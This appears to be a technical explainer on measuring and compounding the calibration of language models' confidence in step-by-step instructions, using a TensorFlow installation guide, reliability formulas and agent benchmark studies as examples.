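# Measuring Calibration in Step-by-Step Instructions Where Small Errors Compound

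## Instructions that depend on every step, and what calibrated confidence means

A procedure is an ordered set of steps for reaching a stated goal, such as a recipe, laboratory protocol, software installation guide or wound-care routine. Language models now write all of these on request, and they can also state how confident they are in a step or in the whole procedure. This confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the step or procedure is right. For example, nine in ten of the guides a model rates at 90% should work. Calibration is harder for procedures than for single questions because one bad step can make the whole procedure fail.

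One example is a ten-step guide to running TensorFlow, an open-source machine learning library, on a computer's graphics card. The guide is shortened from TensorFlow's published instructions for Windows.

1. Install Microsoft's Visual C++ package.
2. Turn on long file paths in Windows.
3. Install Miniconda, a tool for managing Python software.
4. Create a new environment with Python 3.9.
5. Activate the environment.
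6. Install the driver for the NVIDIA graphics card.
7. Install CUDA 11.2 and cuDNN 8.1.0, libraries that let programs compute on the card.
8. Upgrade pip, Python's package installer.
9. Install TensorFlow 2.11.
10. Run a command that lists the graphics cards TensorFlow can use.

Step 9 contains the error. TensorFlow 2.10 was the last version to support graphics cards natively on Windows, so the install command must specify a version below 2.11. The other nine steps are correct, but step 10 returns an empty list. A user described this fault in *Tensorflow GPU Not working on Windows*, a thread on a Google developer forum. The install command the user had copied set no version limit, so it installed 2.11. Every command ran without an error, and TensorFlow worked on the CPU.

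The follower is the person, robot or program that carries out a procedure. Step success means that a step achieves its own immediate purpose, and procedure success means that the follower reaches the goal. In the forum case, the procedure failed even though every step succeeded, including the install command, which did install TensorFlow. But if the purpose of step 9 was to install a version that can use the card, that step failed too. Whoever labels the steps has to decide what each step is for, because that choice determines what "95% confident in step 9" means. Procedure success also depends on the goal, since the same ten steps would have succeeded for someone who only wanted to run TensorFlow on the main processor.

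Requests for this kind of help are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations seek how-to advice. The study sampled one message from each of roughly 1.1 million conversations, starting in May 2024, and used a model to sort them by topic. Recipes, programming and health have their own categories, so 8.5% probably undercounts requests for steps. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which collects how-to procedures from the web to test and train models, cites that estimate but found lower shares, 5.5% and 3.4%, in two public collections of chats. Still, ChatGPT's consumer plans carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 8.5% of that is over 200 million. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and practical guidance, the wider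 category that includes how-to advice, remains among the leading uses.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration can be measured from a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of forecasts. If a single guide rated at 90% fails, that doesn't show whether the ratings are calibrated. Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct cases from incorrect ones.

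Suppose a model writes ten installation guides and states, for each, the probability that it will work. It gives 0.9 to five of them, and four of those work. It gives 0.5 to the other five, and two of those work. (The numbers are invented.)

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the N cases into M groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size $n_m$:

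$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here one bin holds the five guides with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% worked, and the other holds the five with a confidence of 0.5, of which 40% worked. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10, and the model is overconfident in both bins.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

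$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Each of the four successes forecast at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total squared error, and the one failure forecast at 0.9 adds 0.81. Each of the five forecasts of 0.5 adds 0.25, whatever the outcome. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.21. The one confident failure accounts for about 39% of it.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random correct case has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that the correct case has the higher confidence. Six guides that work and four that don't form 24 such pairs. The working guide has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and equal in 10. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

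For comparison, another model forecasts 0.6 for every guide, which is the share of guides that work. The table also includes a corrected version of the original model, with 0.1 subtracted from every forecast.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, so it beats the original model on ECE, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which four guides to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, gives the same warning about models that always predict their average accuracy, so it reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

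The constant forecast does get a worse (higher) Brier score than the original model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1973 decomposition that splits the score into a base-rate term, a penalty for miscalibration and a reward for telling easy cases from hard ones. If a share b of cases succeed, the base-rate term is b(1 − b), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the original model, the penalty adds 0.01 and the reward subtracts 0.04, which gives 0.21. The constant forecast has neither, so its score stays at 0.24.

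A Brier score means little without the base rate. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out for its own benchmark. If 95% of guides worked, a constant forecast of 95% would score about 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish guides that work from guides that fail.

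The Brier score is also strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its true probability. If a guide will work with probability q and the model's stated probability is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The second term is zero only when p = q, so stating a higher or lower probability than q always worsens the expected score.

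AUROC does not detect miscalibration. The first and last rows of the table have the same AUROC because subtracting 0.1 from every forecast does not change their order. A study of an AI agent's work, not of written instructions, shows how widely calibration can differ from the ability to tell successes from failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex review code changes that the same model had produced for 100 software tasks. The reviewer put the chance of success at 73% on average, but 35% of the changes worked. A standard statistical correction cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC before correction was 0.58, and a correction that preserves the order of the forecasts cannot raise it. The corrected forecasts would match the overall failure rate but barely separate the changes that fail from those that work.

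Ten cases are far too few for a real test. With five guides in a bin, one more failure lowers the share correct by 20 percentage points. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, since an overconfident group and an underconfident one can cancel out when they share a bin. Readers often won't find calibration figures for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

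### What a confidence figure covers

A procedure can fail because the text is wrong, because the text is vague, or because the follower slips. Chang and colleagues give an example of wrong text from a model's instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The instructions go straight to the transfer, omitting the 30 days in which the co-owners may come forward to buy the share. Their example of vagueness is a slow-cooker recipe for glazed nuts that leaves out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on. An experienced cook might manage anyway, so the success rate of a vague text depends on who follows it. A follower can also slip when the text is clear and correct, as when the user of the TensorFlow guide forgets step 5 and installs everything in the wrong environment.

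Faults are not rare in human-written guides either. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025), a test of automated software setup, cites a 2020 survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation and release a significant issue, and 63% called inappropriate installation instructions a prevalent concern.

The categories overlap in practice. In the forum thread, the install command was wrong for the stated goal. The page did mention the version requirement, as the user later acknowledged, but the user overlooked it because the instructions still included the CUDA step, which made it seem that the card would work. I think the wrong command, the confusing page and the user's carelessness all contributed, and the maintainers responded by changing the command. Similarly, if a guide works only on certain cards, the fault is in the text when it leaves that out, but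 it is the follower's slip when the guide lists the cards and the follower skips the list.

A confidence figure therefore has to come with a statement of what it covers. Suppose 100 guides are each labeled "95% likely to be correct", and one person follows each guide. 95 of the guides are correct as written, but 19 of the people using those misread them or make mistakes following them. If none of the five faulty guides works, 76 people reach their goal. The label is calibrated as a claim about the text, but it is 19 percentage points too high as a prediction that the user will succeed, which is how the user will most likely read it.

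The scope also determines how to respond to a low figure. Lin and colleagues pair ambiguous requests with asking for clarification, and missing knowledge with looking up the fact. Neither would help a follower who forgot to activate the environment, but a check after step 5 would.

### A written procedure and an agent's run

Much of the research on confidence over many steps concerns AI agents, models that act through tools, read the result and choose the next action. An agent that got the empty list in step 10 could look up the cause, install version 2.10 and check again. A written procedure can't adapt this way because it is fixed before anyone acts. Chang and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive procedures, which exist as text, and executable ones, where carrying out the steps determines whether they are correct.

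Feedback can help a great deal. Eliseeva and colleagues had GPT-4o set up software projects either by writing the whole setup script in a single reply, given a selection of the project's files, or by working as an agent that ran commands and saw their output. On 665 Java and Kotlin projects, the single reply succeeded in 8.57% of cases and the agent in 29.47%. On 329 Python projects, the figures were 5.47% and 6.69%, a difference of four projects. The agent also chose which files to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. These success rates are also out of date. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 75% for its best agent, though on a different set of projects and with a different test of success.

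A written procedure gets a single forecast, made from the text, whereas an agent gets feedback as it works and can update its forecast after every action. An early error need not be fatal, because the agent may retry or change its plan. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that scores an agent's confidence at each step against the eventual result of the run. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates through text, the method reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

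That ability to spot hard tasks in advance might carry over to written instructions, since it needs no feedback. Findings from the middle of a run carry over poorly, because a model writing a guide gets no feedback on each step unless the follower reports back. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and confidence fell during 97% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% with GPT-5.2-Codex, by similar amounts whether the run ended well or badly. Their closest match to a written guide is the review after the run, in which a model reads finished code but cannot execute it. A model rating its own installation guide is in roughly the same position. In that review, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success for work that succeeded 35% of the time.

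Even there the match is partial, because the code runs on a known machine against a fixed set of tests, whereas a guide goes out to strangers with different hardware, skills and patience, and often nobody records whether it worked. The boundary is also not sharp, because a written procedure may include some feedback. In TensorFlow's Linux instructions, if the final check finds no graphics card, the user continues to a further step that links the missing library files. The instructions for native Windows include the check but no further step, so a user whose card isn't found has to ask on a forum.

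## How small step errors combine

Suppose a procedure works only if every step succeeds, and each of its n steps succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happens at the others. The whole procedure then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, ten steps give about 90%, and at 69 steps the figure falls below one half. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the length H at which success has dropped to a chosen rate s:

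$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A guide has a 50% chance of working at about 7 steps when each step succeeds 90% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small improvements to steps that are already reliable therefore allow much longer guides. A 20-step guide works 95% of the time only if each step succeeds 99.7% of the time.

Errors in confidence also grow. Suppose a model states 99% confidence for each of 20 steps, but the steps succeed 97% of the time. The ECE for the steps is only 0.02, which looks excellent. Over the whole procedure, the stated confidence multiplies to about 82% (0.99²⁰) and the success rate to about 54% (0.97²⁰), so an error of two percentage points grows to more than 27. The gap reaches about 39 points at 54 steps and then narrows, but only because both products approach zero.

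Lin and colleagues measured how calibration error grows over chains of four unrelated questions, not over written instructions or an agent's run. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, answered mathematics and trivia questions and gave a confidence for each answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains, when the four confidences were multiplied to forecast the chain's result. A correction that learned from other chains how to combine the four confidences removed most of the error, even though it ignored any dependence between the answers.

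### Steps that succeed or fail together

Steps are often not independent. In the TensorFlow guide, steps 7 and 9 name versions that have to match, and a model with an outdated memory of the version table could easily get both wrong.

The effect on two steps follows from the definition of correlation. Let Y₁ and Y₂ equal 1 when their step succeeds and 0 when it fails, with success rates p₁ and p₂. Both steps succeed exactly when Y₁Y₂ = 1, so the chance of joint success is the average of Y₁Y₂. The covariance is that average minus p₁p₂, and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) for a variable of this kind. Rearranging gives:

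$$\Pr(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 under independence. The second step still succeeds 90% of the time overall, but 95% when the first step succeeds and 45% when it fails.

The range of possible success rates widens as a procedure gains steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds 80% of the time when no two failures ever fall in the same attempt, and 99% of the time when all the failures fall in the same attempts. Multiplying the step rates, which assumes the steps are independent, gives 82%, close to the bottom of this range. When every step is reliable, dependence between steps can raise the success rate well above this product but can lower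 it only slightly.

When steps are less reliable, the product of their confidences can be either too low or too high. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that calibrated steps need not give a calibrated product, and their example can be adapted to instructions. Suppose half the readers of a two-step guide have an old computer, half have a new one, and both steps work only on the new one. Each step works for half the readers, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated for each. The product is 25%, but half the readers finish. If instead step 1 works only on old computers and step 2 only on new ones, 50% is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but nobody finishes. Because the step confidences are the same for both guides, no formula that uses only those confidences can be right about both.

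Multiplication does work with the right numbers. The hazard λₜ is the probability that step t fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. The success rate R of a procedure with T steps is then exactly

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

however strongly the steps depend on each other. In the first guide the hazards are 1/2 and 0, and in the second they are 1/2 and 1. Anyone who plans to multiply a model's step confidences should therefore ask how likely each step is to work if all the steps before it have worked.

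Checking such figures takes a lot of data, because an attempt counts at a given step only if no earlier step failed. If 5% of the remaining attempts fail at each step, about 215 of 1,000 attempts are left after step 30.

Lin and colleagues also work out how far the plain product of success rates can be from the truth. Let pₖ be the success rate of step k over all attempts, and qₖ its success rate over attempts with a clean prefix, meaning that every earlier step succeeded. Rₖ₋₁ is the share of attempts with a clean prefix. The prefix coupling ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and a clean prefix. Then

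$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{k-1}}{R_{k-1}}}\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

For the two-step example, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.95, which matches the earlier figure for the success rate after a success. The first square root grows as fewer attempts remain clean, reaching 1 when half are still clean and 3 when one in ten is. At a step with a 90% success rate, a coupling of only 0.1 therefore shifts that rate by 3 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second.

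The error of the plain product is at most the sum of the gaps between qₖ and pₖ across all steps. This bound is useful only for short procedures. In a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once the couplings reach about 0.13, and so no longer constrains the error.

If the dependence between steps is positive at every step, multiplying the steps' individual probabilities gives too low a chance that they all succeed. Positive dependence therefore can't explain why a product of stated confidences comes out far too high, and overconfidence in the individual steps is the more likely cause. The results from the chains of questions fit this explanation. In the one condition with a measurable positive correlation, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the forecast error, about ten times the effect of dependence (0.048).

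### Dependence in human reliability analysis

Engineers dealt with the same problem decades before language models. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how often people fail when they carry out procedures. Swain and Guttmann described it in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. An analyst starts with a basic success probability p for a task, then picks one of five levels of dependence on the previous task, based on factors such as whether the same person does both tasks and how close together they are in time and place.

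| Dependence | Success after a success | Equivalent correlation | Joint success at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0 | 0.810 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.05 | 0.815 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.14 | 0.823 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.50 | 0.855 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |

For two equally reliable tasks, every formula in the table has the form p + ρ(1 − p), so each level corresponds to a fixed correlation ρ. The example with a correlation of 0.5 matches THERP's high dependence level. The fractions come from expert judgment rather than a fit to data, but they let an analyst put a number on the judgment that two steps would probably go wrong together.

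The same formulas give the chance of a failure after a failure, with the probability of failure in place of p. Suppose a person makes an error 10% of the time and a colleague who checks the work misses an error 10% of the time. If the two are independent, 1% of attempts contain an error that gets past the check. Under high dependence, 5.5% do. Positive dependence raises the chance that every step succeeds, but it also raises the chance that a checker misses the first person's mistake. A model that checks its own installation guide is in the colleague's position, and the error that put a wrong version number in the guide may well recur during the check.

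### Which label a step gets

The two-step guides use local labels, which depend only on whether each step achieves its own immediate purpose. Lin and colleagues contrast these with survival labels, under which a step counts as good only if success is still possible afterward. In the guide that nobody can finish, no reader can succeed after step 1. Under survival labels, step 1 therefore fails for everyone, and a stated confidence of 50% is no longer calibrated.

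With survival labels, a procedure succeeds exactly when all of its steps are good. Calibrated step confidences can still have a miscalibrated product, although Lin and colleagues conclude otherwise. In the guide that works only on new computers, both steps are good for the half of readers who have one. A stated confidence of 50% is therefore calibrated for each step, but the product is 25%, even though half the readers finish. Multiplying still requires each step's probability to be conditional on the earlier steps being good.

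The main drawback of survival labels is that they can't be determined from the step alone. Labeling a step requires finding out whether a successful continuation exists, usually by sampling continuations, and that is close to the original problem of predicting whether the procedure will work.

The labeler also has to decide which continuations to allow. Step 9 of the TensorFlow guide installs version 2.11, but a user who knows the version is the problem can remove it and install 2.10. If the labeler allows that fix, step 9 counts as good because success is still possible. If the labeler allows only the remaining printed steps, step 1 already counts as bad because the guide leads to the wrong version. To single out step 9, the labeler has to allow new, correct steps but forbid undoing old ones.

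Local labels are much easier to obtain, but results can depend heavily on how strict the labels are. Lin and colleagues ran two small open-weight models as agents in the simulated household ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 416. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so every action could get an exact label. They compared repeated runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not be mistaken for dependence between steps.

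| Requirement for a good step | Coupling, Qwen3.5-9B | Coupling, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Is an action the simulator allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| Makes progress toward the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The 95% interval for the smallest figure, 0.021, includes zero. Under the loosest label, nearly every step counts as good (96% of them for Llama), which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, multiplying the step success rates clearly underestimated the share of runs with no bad step. With that label, the product for Qwen was 49% over the first 20 steps, while 62% of runs had no bad step by then. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, while 27% of runs had no bad step. These figures are for agents. In a guide written without feedback, the steps may depend on each other less, or mainly through a wrong assumption present from the start.

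### When a follower can recover

In the model so far, one failed step ruins the procedure. A model with three states allows some errors to be repaired. An attempt is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error that the follower could still repair, and failed if it is beyond repair. At each step, a clean attempt becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated attempt returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability f, and otherwise stays contaminated. The procedure succeeds if the attempt is clean at the end.

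In a 20-step procedure with a = 0.03 and f = 0.1, the chance of success without repair is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, as before. A 10% chance of repair per step raises it to 70%, and a 50% chance raises it to 87%. The probability that a contaminated attempt fails before anyone repairs it is f/(r + f), so over a long procedure the loss per step is roughly a × f/(r + f). When r is 0.5, that loss is 0.5%, down from 3% without repair. Adding a good check to a guide can therefore help as much as cutting the error rate per step to a sixth, provided the follower knows what to do when the check fails.

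The three-state model is too optimistic about recovery because it doesn't count the resources that repairs use. In ALFWorld, repairs use up steps. After a first error, the agents got back to where they had been, measured by the steps remaining to the goal, in 60% of Qwen's runs and 63% of Llama's, but only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, because the agents had used too many steps undoing the damage. A person following a guide has no such limit, but may run out of patience or, in a laboratory, run out of sample.

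Models can also fail to notice their errors. At the step where the first error occurred, both models reported about 85% confidence in their action. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

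Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The sample can't be used to calculate a recovery rate because it contains only failures and excludes runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded.

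Some setups make it impossible to recover from an error. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, had models solve a board puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. They supplied the winning strategy and made each move a separate request that showed only the current position. This kept earlier mistakes out of view but also prevented the model from correcting them. On most moves o4-mini almost never erred, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers did not help on those moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. On a 195-move puzzle, separate moves with voting never succeeded. When o4-mini also worked out eight moves ahead on the doubtful moves and pooled the results, it solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts.

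### A few steps that matter most

Using the average step accuracy overestimates the chance of completing every step correctly when some steps are harder than others. Suppose 190 of 195 independent steps never fail and the other five each fail half the time. The average accuracy is 98.7%, and raising that to the power of 195 gives a predicted success rate of 8%. The true rate is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For any given average, the product of the step accuracies is highest when all the steps are equally reliable.

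Uneven steps can also make long procedures safer than a constant rate would predict. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this argument about tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. They divide n tokens into k key ones, with error rate e_key, and the rest, with a much lower rate e_non:

$$\Pr(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

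How quickly success falls then depends mostly on how k grows with n. If k stops growing, extra length costs almost nothing.

If a ten-step guide has two key decisions that are each right 90% of the time and eight routine steps that are each right 99.9% of the time, the whole guide works 80% of the time. With 40 more routine steps, it still works 77% of the time. Applying the average error rate of the first ten steps to all 50 would predict 35%.

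The argument is plausible for an installation guide, where choosing the versions is the hard part. It is less plausible for a long laboratory protocol in which each stage brings new quantities to get right. Arbuzov and colleagues based their case on other people's findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, but that figure doesn't measure the share of decisive steps in a procedure.

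### How success falls with length

In the largest study here on length and success, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026, *Beyond pass@1*) ran ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, as agents on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. With a standard agent setup, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

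Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts, but their evidence is two selected cases. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo, their other case, fell short of the prediction for medium tasks. When the fourfold rule is applied to all ten models, eight do better on long tasks than it predicts. Measured by how long they take people, the long tasks are at least six times the length of the short ones, and all ten models do better than a sixfold rule predicts.

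The time a task takes a person is a poor substitute for a count of its steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes could need only four to eight actions from an agent. As tasks got longer, the average score for partial completion barely fell for document tasks, from 0.74 to 0.71, but fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly, using artificial tasks and nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. A constant failure rate per step fit best of three curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The clearest exceptions came from a task in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links, one lookup at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the failure rate per step were constant,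 87% success at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen. The success rates on this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on 15 attempts, but the drop from 87% to 13% is too large to attribute to chance.

Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are less useful. Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% might be an average of separate projections for strong and weak models, in which case it would not describe any particular model.

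Sinha and colleagues tested what an error does to the steps after it. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first addition right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

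The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer. In a test with all the steps in a single reply, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

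Khanal and colleagues offer correlated errors as the reason for fast decay, although positive dependence between steps raises the chance that every step succeeds. Positive dependence and faster-than-constant decay can occur in the same data, but only a rising hazard causes the faster decay. The hazard is the chance that a step fails after all earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 80% of the time after a success and 30% of the time after a failure, or 75% overall. Both steps succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts. This is more than the product of the two success rates, 67.5%, because failures tend to fall in the same attempts, but less than the 81% that a constant 90% rate predicts, because the hazard rose from 10% to 20%.

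What happens after the first error therefore can't change the share of runs with no errors. The models' tendency to err after their own mistakes lowers accuracy at later steps and makes recovery less likely where recovery is possible, but it doesn't raise the hazard. The hazard rises when models lose accuracy even with an error-free history. Mittal reports that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third and calls this a rising hazard, but the figures include runs that had already gone wrong. The collapse between eight and sixteen links is better evidence of a rising hazard.

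Mixing easy and hard cases has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all guides have a hazard of 1% at every step and the other half 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the high-hazard guides have failed, and the average among the survivors is 2.2%, although no guide has become safer. A collection of varied tasks, like the one Khanal and colleagues used, can therefore show slow decay even if the hazard is constant or rising within each task.

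### From half the time to 99% of the time

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A 50% success rate is too low for most instructions that people depend on, so the 99% time horizon would be more relevant.

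Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, from its 50% horizon. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute a human would need for the task, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. The 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

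The constant-hazard assumption fitted METR's earlier data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that agents seldom recover from a mistake.

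People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors. Alternatively, the group may have included people of different ability, which produces a falling hazard just as a mixture of good and bad guides does.

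In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k that lets the hazard change over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The horizon for a success rate s becomes

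$$T_s=T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. In the 27-hour example, that is 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes. If the 50% horizon is held fixed, a falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early.

The fit compares tasks of different lengths and does not track the hazard within individual runs, so a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain some or all of the decline. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, in which the agent gets feedback as it works, so neither 84 seconds nor 23 minutes can be converted into a number of written steps.

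The data don't show which curve is right at 99%. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organization doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is broken, an agent that completes every working task scores 99%.

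## Judging whether a step or a procedure is correct

The examples so far have assumed that each case is already labeled correct or incorrect. Researchers get these labels by comparing a procedure with a reference text, having a person or a model apply written criteria, planting errors in a correct procedure, or having a person or a machine carry out the steps. All these methods mislabel some cases, and wrong labels can make well-calibrated confidence look poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

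### Sources of labels

Comparing a procedure's text with a reference takes the fewest resources of any method. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases the two share, and a procedure that scores above a cutoff is labeled correct. This works poorly for instructions. The faulty TensorFlow guide differs from a correct one by a single version number, so it would score almost perfectly, while a correct guide in different words could score badly. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that BLEU and ROUGE labels differ substantially from each other and from the labels given by model judges. The results also depend on the cutoff. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. One version of ROUGE matched the human labels well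 with a cutoff of 0.1 but only moderately well at 0.3.

Written criteria can allow for different wording. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used some kind of automated judge, but only 14 of those checked the judge against people. A judge who only reads the text also misses faults that depend on outside facts. For example, someone who doesn't know about the version limit would pass the faulty TensorFlow guide.

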